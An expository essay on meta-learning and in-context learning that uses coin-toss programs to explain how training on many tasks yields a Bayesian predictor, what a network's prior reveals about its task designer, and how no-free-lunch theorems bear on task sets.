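# Whether systems trained on many tasks learn a model of the process that generates those tasks

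## Tasks, priors and what it means to model their source

Meta-learning trains a system on many related problems so that it can learn a new problem of the same kind from little data. Large language models nearly fit this description, since they train on many kinds of text and then adapt to what a user types. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) call such models implicitly meta-trained, on a rich mixture of data sources that nobody has written down.

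A system that learns in this way has to pick up what its training problems have in common. Part of what they have in common comes from the choices of whoever selected the problems or wrote the program that produced them. The system might learn only the statistics of the problems, or it might also learn the rule behind them, the habits of whoever wrote the rule, or even what that person wanted. This matters to people who propose restricting AI systems to narrow technical tasks. If a system can infer a good deal about people from the engineering problems they set, the restriction withholds less information from it than it seems to.

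### A program that draws coins

In the simplest case, a programmer writes code that repeatedly picks a new coin, tosses it a hundred times, and prints the results as a string of heads and tails. The coins differ in their bias, or chance of landing heads. A neural network reads each string from left to right and, before each toss, outputs a probability of heads. It is given only the tosses, not the bias.

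Each coin is a *task*, meaning one learning problem, and the *task distribution* gives the probabilities with which the program draws its coins. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses two such distributions. In the first, the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and in the second, it is any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. We call the corresponding programs the two-coin program and the any-coin program.

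The programmer scores the network by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If heads comes up, the loss is 1 bit for a network that gave heads a probability of 0.5, 0.32 bits for one that gave it 0.8, and 2.32 bits for one that gave it 0.2. Genewein and colleagues describe training as a loop. The programmer's code clears the network's memory of the last string, draws a coin, and tosses it to produce a new string. It then shifts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its computation, a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that string.

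After many thousands of rounds, the weights are fixed, so the network can learn about a new coin only from the tosses in its input. This is *in-context learning*, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines as prediction from a context of examples by a predictor whose parameters do not change. Over the whole of training, the weights come to encode what the coins share, while the activations, the intermediate values computed from the input, adapt to the current coin within a single string.

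Now imagine an ideal predictor that knows the program but not the coin. Its *prior* is the probability that it gives to each possible coin before the first toss, and its *posterior* is the same list of probabilities after it has taken the tosses into account. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Multiply each coin's prior probability by the probability that this coin would have produced the observed tosses, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. The *Bayesian predictor* averages the forecasts of all possible coins, each weighted by its posterior probability:

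P(heads next | tosses so far) = Σ P(coin | tosses so far) × P(heads | coin)

Suppose that ten tosses have given six heads and four tails. Under the two-coin program, the 0.8 coin is 16 times as likely as the 0.2 coin to have produced them. Its posterior probability is therefore 16/17, and the forecast for heads is about 0.76. Under the any-coin program, the forecast follows Laplace's formula, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which gives 7/12, or about 0.58. The forecasts differ only because the programs differ. If the two-coin program generated the tosses, the expected log loss on the next toss is 0.79 bits for the first forecast and 0.89 bits for the second. Training on log loss therefore pushes a network towards the first, since no predictor that isn't told which coin was used has a lower expected loss.

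Zhao points out that for any finite set of examples, many rules fit all of them but disagree about the next case, so a forecast always depends partly on a prior.

The word "prior" can mislead here because statisticians often use it for a belief they choose for want of anything better. In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, Baxter (2019) calls this a subjective prior and distinguishes it from an *objective* prior, the distribution from which an environment actually draws tasks. In his example of face recognition, the environment contains tasks such as recognising Jon, recognising Mary, or telling whether a face is smiling, but not the countless arbitrary ways of sorting images that a network could also compute. In the coin case, the objective prior is a line of code, but the trained network contains no such line. Researchers attribute a prior to a network when its forecasts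 match those of a Bayesian predictor with that prior. An *elicited prior* is an outsider's estimate of it based only on the network's answers. The string with six heads and four tails would be a fair first test, since a forecast near 0.76 points to one program and a forecast near 0.58 to the other.

### From purposes to examples

The programmer is the *designer*, the person (or, in other cases, the group) whose choices determine how the tasks are generated. Suppose she wants a network that can spot a loaded coin after a few tosses. Several steps lie between that goal and the strings the network receives.

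| Link | In the coin case |
|---|---|
| Purposes | She wants a quick detector of loaded coins |
| Design choices | Two biases, far apart and equally common; a hundred tosses per coin; log loss as the score |
| Generating process | The running program, with its random-number generator |
| Task distribution | Bias 0.2 with probability ½, bias 0.8 with probability ½ |
| Sampled tasks | The coins that the program happened to draw during training |
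| Examples | The printed strings of heads and tails |

Designers routinely translate their purposes into design choices. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this step as asking what property a class of tasks must have for the trained system to gain a desired capability. The designer's aims therefore shape the tasks, but the network receives only what is in the last row of the table, and some information is lost at every step leading to it.

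A hundred tosses leave some doubt about a coin's bias. If 510 of a thousand sampled coins favour heads, the program could be choosing between the two kinds of coin with equal odds or with odds of 51 to 49. Different programs can also produce exactly the same task distribution. For example, a program could always toss the 0.8 coin and swap the labels for heads and tails in a random half of the strings. Its output would have the same statistics as the two-coin program's, so no number of tosses could distinguish them. Even someone who read the code might not learn its purpose, because a casino inspector, a statistics teacher and a neural network researcher could all have written the same twenty lines.

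Some observers could still infer the upper rows of the table. A person who learned that all the coins had a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 would probably guess that somebody had picked the numbers, because they are round and symmetric around 0.5. That guess depends on knowing about people, including that they like round numbers. Coin tosses don't provide this knowledge, so a network trained only on tosses has no basis for the guess, but a language model might have plenty of relevant knowledge from its other training data.

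Writers on the subject mean different things by a source. For Feder and Urbanke, a source is a random process with particular parameters, such as one coin, and training can reveal the task distribution, meaning the family of sources and the prior over them, but nothing above it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, write more broadly of the "world" behind the data. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, this world includes the people who drew the digits with pen and paper. For a network that predicts the text of product reviews, it includes the reviewers and their emotions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that large language models have internal representations but stays neutral on whether these concern only features of text or also features of the wider world.

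So the claim that a network models the source of its data is incomplete until it says which link it means. For the coins, it could mean that the network tracks the bias of the current coin, that its forecasts incorporate the right mixture of coins, or that it represents the fact that a person wanted loaded coins detected. The first two claims are modest and easy to test. The third is a different kind of claim, and evidence for the first two does not support it. For language models, "the designer" is also ambiguous, because millions of writers with their own purposes produce the training text and a much smaller group of engineers then selects and filters it. A claim about the designer has to say whether it means the writers, the engineers, or both.

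### Four questions about any such claim

Even with the link fixed, the verb "to model" covers several different things. Four questions separate them:

1. Does the system behave as if it knew the source?
2. Do its internal states carry information about the source?
3. Can an outsider read that information out?
4. Can the system state it, and use it for something new?

A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the next.

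The first concerns outputs only. Ortega and colleagues write only that meta-learned systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. The natural test is to compare a network's forecasts with those of a Bayesian predictor that is given the program. Feder and Urbanke call this the *informed* Bayesian predictor. It has the family of sources and the prior, but not the parameters behind the particular string. Even a perfect match would not show how the network produces its forecasts. For strings of ten tosses, the programmer could compute the right forecast for each of the 1,023 possible beginnings, from the empty string to the strings of nine tosses, and store the results in a table. The table would give the same forecasts as the Bayesian predictor without estimating a bias. Li and colleagues make the same point with noughts and crosses, where a lookup table of move sequences could predict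 every board position, but hardly anyone would say that it has a model of the game.

The second question is about information, which has an exact definition. The *mutual information* between two variables is the amount by which the uncertainty about one falls when the other becomes known. Yetman's example is smoke, which carries information about fire. Even a network state that merely copies the tosses carries information about the coin, because the tosses do. Li and colleagues therefore count a model inside a network as *learned* only if no equally simple function of the raw input would yield the same thing. The share of heads so far fails this condition because it is just an average of the inputs, so finding it inside the network shows almost nothing about what the network has learned.

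The task distribution is also harder to detect in a network's activations than the individual task is. The coin's bias changes from string to string, so a researcher can check whether the activations change with it. But a network trained only on the two-coin program has the same prior for every input, and no state can carry information about a quantity that never varies. To study how a network holds its prior, researchers have to compare networks trained on different programs, or train one network on several programs and look for the state that distinguishes the programs.

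Information can also be present in a form that an outsider can't read directly. Researchers usually extract it with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's activations fitted to predict some property, here the bias. They keep the probe simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could work out the bias from any copy of the tosses, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so. Even a simple probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, warns that activations can contain information that later computation never uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, though only the streets matter to someone walking. To test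 whether a network uses the information, researchers must intervene by overwriting the activations with those that go with a 0.8 coin and checking whether the forecast moves to match.

The last question needs a different kind of test. The coin network's only output is a probability of heads. Even if a probe could easily recover the bias from its activations, the network could not report the bias or use it for another task, such as judging whether two strings came from the same coin. A language model can answer in words, but its answer might not come from the computation that produces its forecasts. Suppose a model receives a few hundred strings from the two-coin program and, when asked, names 0.2 and 0.8 as the biases. It may have worked them out from the tosses, or it may have seen them in its training text, since Feder and Urbanke use these numbers in their experiments, as do Genewein and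 colleagues. Repeating the test with biases that no paper has used would show which it did.

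## Why training on many tasks yields a Bayesian predictor

The programmer's code only adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss, without explicitly defining a prior. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless show, in a few lines of algebra, that the best predictor such training can produce is the Bayesian one, with the programmer's task distribution as its prior.

### From average loss to Bayes' rule

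A network that forecasts one toss at a time also assigns a probability to every whole string, namely the product of its forecasts for the tosses that occurred. Call this probability Q(string). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the losses on the single tosses add up to −log Q(string). Training aims to make this total low on average, over all the coins and strings that the program could produce:

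average loss = Σ over coins P(coin) × Σ over strings P(string | coin) × [−log Q(string)]

The network reads the tosses and not the coin, so Q(string) is the same whichever coin produced the string. We can therefore add up over the coins first:

P(string) = Σ over coins P(coin) × P(string | coin)

average loss = −Σ over strings P(string) × log Q(string)

P(string) is the *mixture* over tasks, the overall frequency of each string in the program's output. The average loss is the *cross-entropy* between the mixture and the network's probabilities, Q. It is the sum of the mixture's entropy and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The entropy measures how unpredictable the program's output is and does not depend on the network. The divergence is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the strings follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q(string) equals P(string) for every string.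 So the mixture is the predictor with the lowest average loss.

The predictor's probability of heads after some tosses is P(those tosses, then heads) divided by P(those tosses). Each coin contributes P(coin) × P(tosses | coin) to the denominator, and its share of the total is its posterior probability. The quotient is therefore the average of the coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which is the Bayesian prediction.

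Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the two-coin program prints 10,000 strings of two tosses. About 5,000 begin with heads, 4,000 from the 0.8 coin and 1,000 from the 0.2 coin. The second toss is also heads in about 3,200 of the strings from the 0.8 coin and 200 of those from the 0.2 coin, so heads follows heads in 3,400 of 5,000 cases, or 68%. A network that only matched this frequency would forecast 0.68. Bayes' rule also gives 0.68, because the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin after one head is 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule, meaning that among all the strings that begin in a certain way, the coins occur in their posterior proportions. They call the result *amortized* inference, since the averaging over coins happens during training and the finished network only has to map tosses to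 a forecast.

The prior also limits how badly the Bayesian predictor can do on any one coin. P(string) is a sum that includes the term for the true coin, so it is at least P(true coin) × P(string | true coin). The predictor's total loss is therefore at most −log P(true coin) higher than the loss of someone who knows the coin. For the two-coin program, this limit is one bit for a string of any length. If the programmer had included a third coin with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit for that coin would be about ten bits. The rarer a task is in training, the more evidence the predictor needs before it adapts to that task.

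### How the designer's choice shows in the forecasts

Suppose that one designer wrote the two-coin program and another the any-coin program. The optimal forecasts of heads after ten tosses are these:

| Heads in ten tosses | Two-coin program | Any-coin program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.917 |

After five heads the two forecasts are the same, so someone who tested only this case would learn nothing about the program. After six heads, the first predictor's forecast is much further from 0.5 than the second's. After ten, it is closer to 0.5 than the second's, because the first predictor's forecast is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8 and always stays between them.

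The first predictor's forecast depends only on the surplus of heads over tails, because every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and every tail divides them by four. The surplus is two after six heads in ten tosses and still two after 51 in a hundred, so the forecast is 0.765 in both cases. The any-coin forecast has fallen to 52/102, or 0.51, after the hundred tosses. The first predictor's forecast would look odd to anyone who didn't know that the first designer's program contains no fair coin, since to most people 51 heads in a hundred would suggest one.

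### What a complete set of forecasts determines

Someone who knew the optimal forecast after every possible string of coin tosses could recover the prior over the coin's bias, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. A random sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering any finite number of its elements never changes the probability, so that heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias have this property. De Finetti proved the converse, that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias is drawn from some distribution. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) restates the theorem for networks that predict sequences and stresses that this distribution is unique. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) concludes that learning to predict such a sequence step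 by step amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that generated it.

The outsider can recover the prior from the program's forecasts during an unbroken run of heads. The product of the first n forecasts is the probability of n heads in a row. This probability is the average of (bias)ⁿ over the prior, called the prior's n-th *moment*. For the any-coin program, the first three forecasts are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the first three moments are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. For the two-coin program, the forecasts are 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765, and the moments are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26. No two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 share the same infinite list of moments, so the full list of forecasts determines the prior.

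Training strings are finite, however. The probability of a string with h heads and t tails is the average of (bias)ʰ × (1 − bias)ᵗ over the prior. Expanding this product gives powers of the bias no higher than h + t, so the probabilities of strings of length T depend only on the first T moments of the prior.

A third program uses two equally common coins with biases of ½ ± 1/√12, or about 0.211 and 0.789. The first three moments of the bias are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as for the any-coin program. Over three tosses, both programs therefore print three heads with probability 1/4, three tails with probability 1/4, and each of the six mixed strings with probability 1/12. If the programmer trains a network on strings of three tosses, either program gives her the same strings in the same proportions, and so the same optimal forecasts. The programs first differ at the fourth toss. After three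 heads, the Bayesian probability of another head is 0.800 for the any-coin program and 0.778 for the two-coin program.

Longer strings narrow the range of possible priors, since each further toss fixes one more moment of the prior, but they never narrow it to a single prior. For strings of a hundred tosses, 51 suitably chosen coins with suitable probabilities reproduce the any-coin program exactly. So even a perfect predictor trained on unlimited data may not show whether the designer had in mind a short list of coins or a continuous range.

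A trained network meets de Finetti's condition only if its own forecasts are exchangeable, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out. Training on coin flips doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, then gives tails 0.32 after a head and heads 0.30 after a tail. It therefore gives heads-tails a probability of 0.16 and tails-heads 0.15, whereas any prior over coins would make the two equal. Such order effects are a practical concern for the *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, because it receives each item's position along with the item. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, regards them as departures from the Bayesian ideal. A prior elicited from a network with order effects is at best an approximation.

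The theorem also requires sequences that could continue indefinitely. For example, a program that prints heads-tails or tails-heads with equal probability has exchangeable output, but that output can't come from a mixture of coins, because any such mixture would sometimes produce heads-heads or tails-tails.

The theorem also does not show what is inside a network. A coin's bias is the share of heads in an infinite sequence of tosses, so uncertainty about the bias is the same as uncertainty about future tosses, as *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* explains. A prior attributed to a network because of the theorem is therefore only another description of the network's forecasts.

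### Designers that no string can tell apart

Different people can produce the same task distribution, just as different programs can. Suppose two employees choose coins, and each coin is equally likely to come from either of them. One prefers coins that favour heads and picks each bias with a probability density proportional to the bias. The other prefers coins that favour tails and picks with a density proportional to one minus the bias. The two preferences cancel, so together they supply every bias between 0 and 1 equally often. Strings generated with their coins have exactly the same statistics as those from the any-coin program, although neither employee chose coins uniformly or intended to.

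Strings read one at a time carry no evidence that two people picked the coins. That would change if the network read several strings together, all from coins that the same employee had picked. The chance that the first tosses of two coins both come up heads would then be 5/18, against 1/4 if the choices were independent. After a head from the first coin, the best forecast for the second would be a 5/9 chance of heads. Training on log loss would favor a network that tracks which employee picked the coins, because that would improve its forecasts. How much a system can learn about its designers thus depends on how much of their work it sees in a single input. Even so, one employee with two moods would produce the same data as two employees with steady tastes.

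### Inputs outside the training data

The derivation determines the forecasts only for strings that the program can produce. If a beginning never occurs, its probability is zero, so calculating the forecast would mean dividing by zero, and no choice of forecast changes the average loss. This happens when a network trained on sequences of three tosses has to forecast a fourth. Ortega and colleagues note that on inputs longer than those in training, a network's accuracy depends on how well it happens to generalize.

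Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated the effect with a small artificial language. Each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it obeys two rules: the numbers match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a transformer on this language and then gave it beginnings that break the second rule, such as "abaa". Such beginnings can still be completed so that the numbers match, and the transformer did this in 43.7% of cases, on average over 20 training runs. Two further transformers received extra training on such beginnings, one with helpful examples and one with misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but followed the first rule at widely different rates on these beginnings. The researchers conclude that the 43.7% came from the biases of the network and its training procedure, since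 the loss did not depend on it.

Something similar happens when an input is possible but very rare. Ferenc Huszár, senior author on that paper, gives an example in a short note, *A Research Question*. A programmer trains a network on two kinds of sequence, in which one symbol turns up either a third or two thirds of the time. She then shows it a sequence in which the share is one half. If the sequences are coin tosses, each head doubles the odds in favour of the coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, and each tail halves them. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is not unusual, and it produces odds of about a thousand to one. A strict Bayesian predictor would then be nearly certain of one of the two coins, although neither is correct. Its loss would be about 1.08 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of one half. Huszár notes that a network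 might follow Bayes' rule here, do better than Bayes' rule by continuing to give weight to both coins, or produce nonsense.

The training data do little to determine which of these it will be. Perfectly balanced strings make up about 14% of the program's output at ten tosses, one string in 4,500 at a hundred, and fewer than one in 10²⁷ at a thousand, so networks that treat long balanced strings quite differently have almost the same training loss.

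Reizinger and colleagues turn this into a general result about in-context learning. They consider training text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols while moving between unobserved states. Earlier work had proved that an ideal predictor of such text learns new tasks from enough examples in its input. Reizinger and colleagues show that for any tolerance, however small, and sufficiently long inputs, some other predictor comes within that tolerance of the ideal one in Kullback–Leibler divergence but still gives the wrong answers. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but doesn't show that training finds them. Transformers do learn in context, but low loss alone can't explain why. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that a network will keep behaving like a Bayesian predictor when its input is unusual.

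### What the derivation takes for granted

The result describes the minimizer of the average loss, and Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds this minimizer. The network must first be able to represent the Bayesian predictor. This is easy for coins because the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the 1,023 possible beginnings of a ten-toss string reduce to 55 pairs of counts of heads and tails. For tasks without such regularities, the number of cases a network must distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the input. A network that is too small can at best achieve the smallest divergence its capacity allows, and its errors will tend to fall on rare strings because the divergence weights strings by their frequency.

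Training must also succeed, which depends on the optimization method and on how smoothly the loss changes with the weights. And the tasks must come from the distribution in question. If the second designer draws a hundred biases once and reuses them throughout training, the minimizer is a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those hundred coins, regardless of the prior she intended. If a user later supplies coins from elsewhere, the network's prior is wrong for them. Experiments are needed to find out how nearly real networks satisfy these conditions, and in small experiments with known programs, their agreement with the Bayesian predictor can be very close.

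The derivation does not require anyone to have designed the tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe how meta-learning can arise from one long stream of data. A system with a finite number of memory states must eventually return to some state repeatedly. Cutting the stream at each return divides it into pieces, and each piece can count as a task whose hidden parameter is the state of the data source when the piece began. Training on the stream then amounts to training on many tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider it a drawback that what the system learns this way is hard to control. The system can therefore acquire a prior that nobody chose, which reflects the data source and the system's own memory.

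### How close finite training comes

A network with finite training will not match the Bayesian predictor exactly. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) derive bounds on the gap in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. Their tasks are regression problems in which the network sees inputs with noisy outputs and must predict the output for a new input. The program that generates the tasks first picks a type of function, such as straight lines or a certain family of curves, and then a particular function of that type. Predictions are scored by squared error, so the best prediction is the posterior mean, which is the average of all the functions' values at the new input, weighted by the functions' posterior probabilities.

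The error then splits into two parts:

average error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the Bayesian one. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty about the task that remains given the examples, whatever the predictor. For example, after six heads in ten tosses of a coin from the two-coin program, the posterior mean of the bias is 0.765 and the posterior variance is 0.020. A network that answers 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.024, made up of a Bayes gap of 0.004, which more training can remove, and the posterior variance of 0.020, which only more tosses can reduce. Expected squared error splits this way for every predictor and every type of network. Fan restates the split for log loss, where the Bayesian predictor is again the unique minimizer and the gap is the excess loss.

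Wakayama and Suzuki go on to bound the gap. Let N be the number of training inputs, each with its own task, p the number of examples in each, and m the number of features that the network computes from an example. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where d is the dimension of an example and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. More features allow a closer approximation, so the first term falls as m grows. They also take more data to fit, so the second term rises. The last term contains only the number of tasks. However long the inputs are, this part of the bound shrinks only with further tasks. That is what one would expect, since a million tosses of one coin say nothing about how the program chooses coins.

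The bound applies to a simplified transformer that averages all its examples with equal weight. In a standard transformer the weights depend on the input, and Wakayama and Suzuki leave that case open. However, they trained a standard transformer with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The gap between the model's predictions and the Bayesian ones generally shrank as they increased either the number or length of the training inputs. A formula with the shape of the bound accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of the two quantities accounted for 3% or less. Wakayama and Suzuki take this as support for the general shape of the bound, but not for its exact constants or exponents.

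They also show that if the test inputs have a different distribution from the training inputs but the tasks stay the same, the Bayes gap changes by at most a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. This is consistent with the examples of arbitrary behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the theorem assumes that neither the Bayesian prediction nor the network's output changes abruptly, which rules out sudden departures from the Bayesian prediction close to the training data. The theorem does not cover a change in the tasks themselves, such as Huszár's fair coin.

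Another of their theorems shows that if each new example on average favours the true task type over each rival by some fixed margin, a Bayesian predictor's error from confusing types falls exponentially with the number of examples. In the GPT-2 experiment, about three examples were often enough to identify the type. The same holds for the coins, where ten tosses of the 0.8 coin produce on average six more heads than tails, giving odds of 4,096 to 1 against the 0.2 coin.

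This speed makes the designer's choices harder to infer from the network's forecasts. After 800 heads in a thousand tosses, the two-coin forecast is 0.800 and the any-coin forecast is 0.799, although the priors have almost nothing in common. The prior affects the forecasts most when the input is short, or when the evidence points to a task that the designer left out. In the second case, though, the input may be very different from anything in training, and the forecasts may then depend more on the network's architecture than on the designer's prior. Short inputs of a familiar kind are therefore a safer way to test the prior's effect.

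## No-free-lunch theorems and the choices built into useful task sets

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that, averaged over all possible tasks, no method of learning from examples predicts unseen cases better than guessing. A designer who trained a network on every possible task equally often, to keep her own preferences out of it, would therefore give it nothing to learn. A useful task set must favour some tasks over others. This suggests that the set reflects its designer's preferences, but whether it does depends on what determines which tasks are favoured.

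### Sixteen functions

Suppose a task is a function that labels each of four inputs 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. The learner sees the labels of the first three inputs and has to guess the label of the fourth. Whatever the first three labels are, exactly two of the 16 functions fit them, and one labels the fourth input 0 while the other labels it 1. For example, if the first three labels are 0, 0, 0, the function could be 0000 or 0001.

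A learner is a rule that guesses the fourth label from each of the eight possible triples of the other three. Two functions fit each triple, and the guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Each of the 256 possible learners is therefore right for 8 of the 16 functions, whether it guesses 0 or 1 after three zeros.

Now suppose the designer makes some functions more likely than others. Half the time, her program picks a constant function, 0000 or 1111 with equal probability. The other half, it picks uniformly from all sixteen functions. The prior probability of 0000 is then 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, while that of 0001 is only 1/32. After three zeros, the fourth label is 0 with probability 0.9. A learner that always continues constant patterns is right in 75% of all tasks, and one that always breaks them is right in 25%. If the designer had put the extra weight on 0001 and 1110 instead, the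 two scores would be swapped, so a learner's advantage depends on how well its rule matches the distribution she chose.

These scores count right and wrong guesses. Log loss separates learners even on the uniform distribution, because it penalizes confidence. A forecast of 0.9 for either label has an average loss of 1.74 bits, while a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest possible average loss, 1 bit. Training on the uniform distribution would therefore teach a network to always answer 0.5. On the tilted distribution, the best forecast after three zeros has an average loss of only 0.47 bits.

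### What Wolpert proved

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result. For two labels, it concerns a finite or countable set of inputs, with any distribution over them, and a training sample that leaves some inputs unseen. Each input has its own probability of the label 1, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 and is independent of the probabilities for the other inputs. Then, for every learning algorithm and every sample size,

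average error on unseen inputs = 1/2

where the average covers both the possible labellings and the possible samples. In terms of the coins, each input has its own coin from the any-coin program, and tosses of one coin reveal nothing about another. Whatever the sample contained, the label of an unseen input is therefore 1 with probability 1/2, and any guess is wrong half the time.

In Wolpert's formulation of the result, for any two algorithms there are "as many" labellings on which the first has the lower error as on which the second does. This holds even when one is cross-validation, a standard procedure that chooses the method with the lowest error on held-out data, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method with the highest. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the counterpart for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They showed that all methods that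 never revisit a point perform equally well when averaged over all possible cost functions on a finite space.

The restriction to unseen inputs rarely matters, even though most learning theory counts errors on all inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with 40 binary features, all inputs equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples. The expected error on unseen inputs then differs from the expected error on all inputs by less than about one in a million.

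### Whether a uniform distribution is neutral

On the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Martin Sewell writes that Wolpert's theorem calls the whole of science into question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this kind of reading gives the uniform distribution special status without justification. Weighting all labellings equally means assuming that the next label is still fifty-fifty, however many examples one has seen. This assumption makes learning impossible, so all learners do equally badly under it.

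The coins show the same thing. If all strings of heads and tails are equally likely, each toss is an independent toss of a fair coin, so past tosses don't help predict later ones. The any-coin program instead makes all biases equally likely, so a run of heads makes another head more likely. A designer who wants to treat all possibilities equally still has to choose what counts as a possibility.

Wolpert replied to critics of the uniform distribution that anyone who replaces it with another prior over tasks could just as well pick one that favours the rival algorithm, and that neither algorithm comes out ahead across all such priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the assumption of uniformity from tasks to priors. They keep a weaker theorem, which requires no averaging, that any rule taking only data as input does badly in some situation where another such rule does well.

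Many standard algorithms take a second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a *model*: a prior, or a list of candidate classifiers. For example, *empirical risk minimization* picks the classifier on the list that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier on the list by at most

√(ln(number of classifiers) / (2 × number of examples))

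With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1.9 percentage points. The reverse method, which picks the classifier with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst classifier on the list. The bound holds for every source, so it also holds on average under Wolpert's uniform distribution. The two results are compatible because under that distribution, when the bound is tight, the best and worst classifiers on the list both have expected errors close to one half. The algorithm still finds the best one, but it does little better than guessing.

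This distinction applies well to meta-learning. A trained network with fixed weights is a rule that takes only data, with its bias already built in. The procedure that trained it also took a task distribution, which served as a model. The guarantee that training leads to the Bayesian predictor holds only relative to the designer's distribution, so it doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorem. Empirical success on other distributions needs a separate explanation. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), which builds on Sterkenburg and Grünwald's analysis, concludes that no model has a justification that holds in every situation.

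### From the tilt to the designer

One could argue that every useful network has absorbed some of its designer's choices. On this argument, a task set is worth learning from only if it favors some possible tasks over others, someone had to choose which tasks to favor, and training turns that bias into the network's prior.

Useful task sets must make some functions more likely than others. Suppose there are four inputs with binary labels, and the learner may have to guess any one label from the other three. All learners then perform equally well on average only if flipping a single label never changes a function's probability. A series of such flips can turn any function into any other, so equal performance requires all sixteen functions to be equally likely.

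It is less clear that somebody had to supply the preference for constant functions. Suppose four light sensors sit in one room, with a wiring fault that makes their readings random half the time. When the wiring works, all four read light by day and dark by night. If day and night are equally long, a programmer who records the sensors at random moments gets exactly the distribution that the first designer invented, and a network trained on either source would give the same forecasts. The designer chose to favor constant functions, but in the programmer's data that preference comes from the room, and she chose only where to put the sensors.

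Real task sets lie between these two cases. Researchers who train networks for tabular data entirely on invented datasets choose the tilt themselves. Baxter's example of face recognition is closer to the sensor case, since the designer does not decide which arrangements of pixels make up a face. But a designer who copies tasks from the world still makes choices. If the programmer had put the four sensors in four cities on different continents, 0000 and 1111 would have been much rarer. Where people supply the labels, the designer also copies their habits.

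The tilt also doesn't fully determine the network's prior, because the network has a bias of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat deep learning as a hard case for their separation of algorithm and model. Large networks can represent almost any continuous function, so the list of candidates excludes hardly anything. The bias comes instead from *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual training method, which tends to end up at solutions that are simple in certain measurable ways. Part of a trained network's prior thus comes from an architecture and a training method that the designer of the tasks may have adopted ready-made.

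### A general preference for simple functions

If most real tasks share a bias, finding it in a task set reveals little about who built the set. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that most real tasks do share a bias towards simplicity. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces the data. Almost all strings are incompressible by this measure, because there are too few short programs to produce them. At most about two in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

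From this they derive a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels in a dataset are uniformly random, then with high probability the number of bits any classifier saves in describing them is not much more than the length of the classifier itself, so it can beat guessing only by storing the answers. Real labels, however, are often compressible. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on datasets of tables and of photographs, compressed the networks, and used their predictions to encode the labels. In most cases, the compressed network and the encoded labels together took up far less space than the labels alone.

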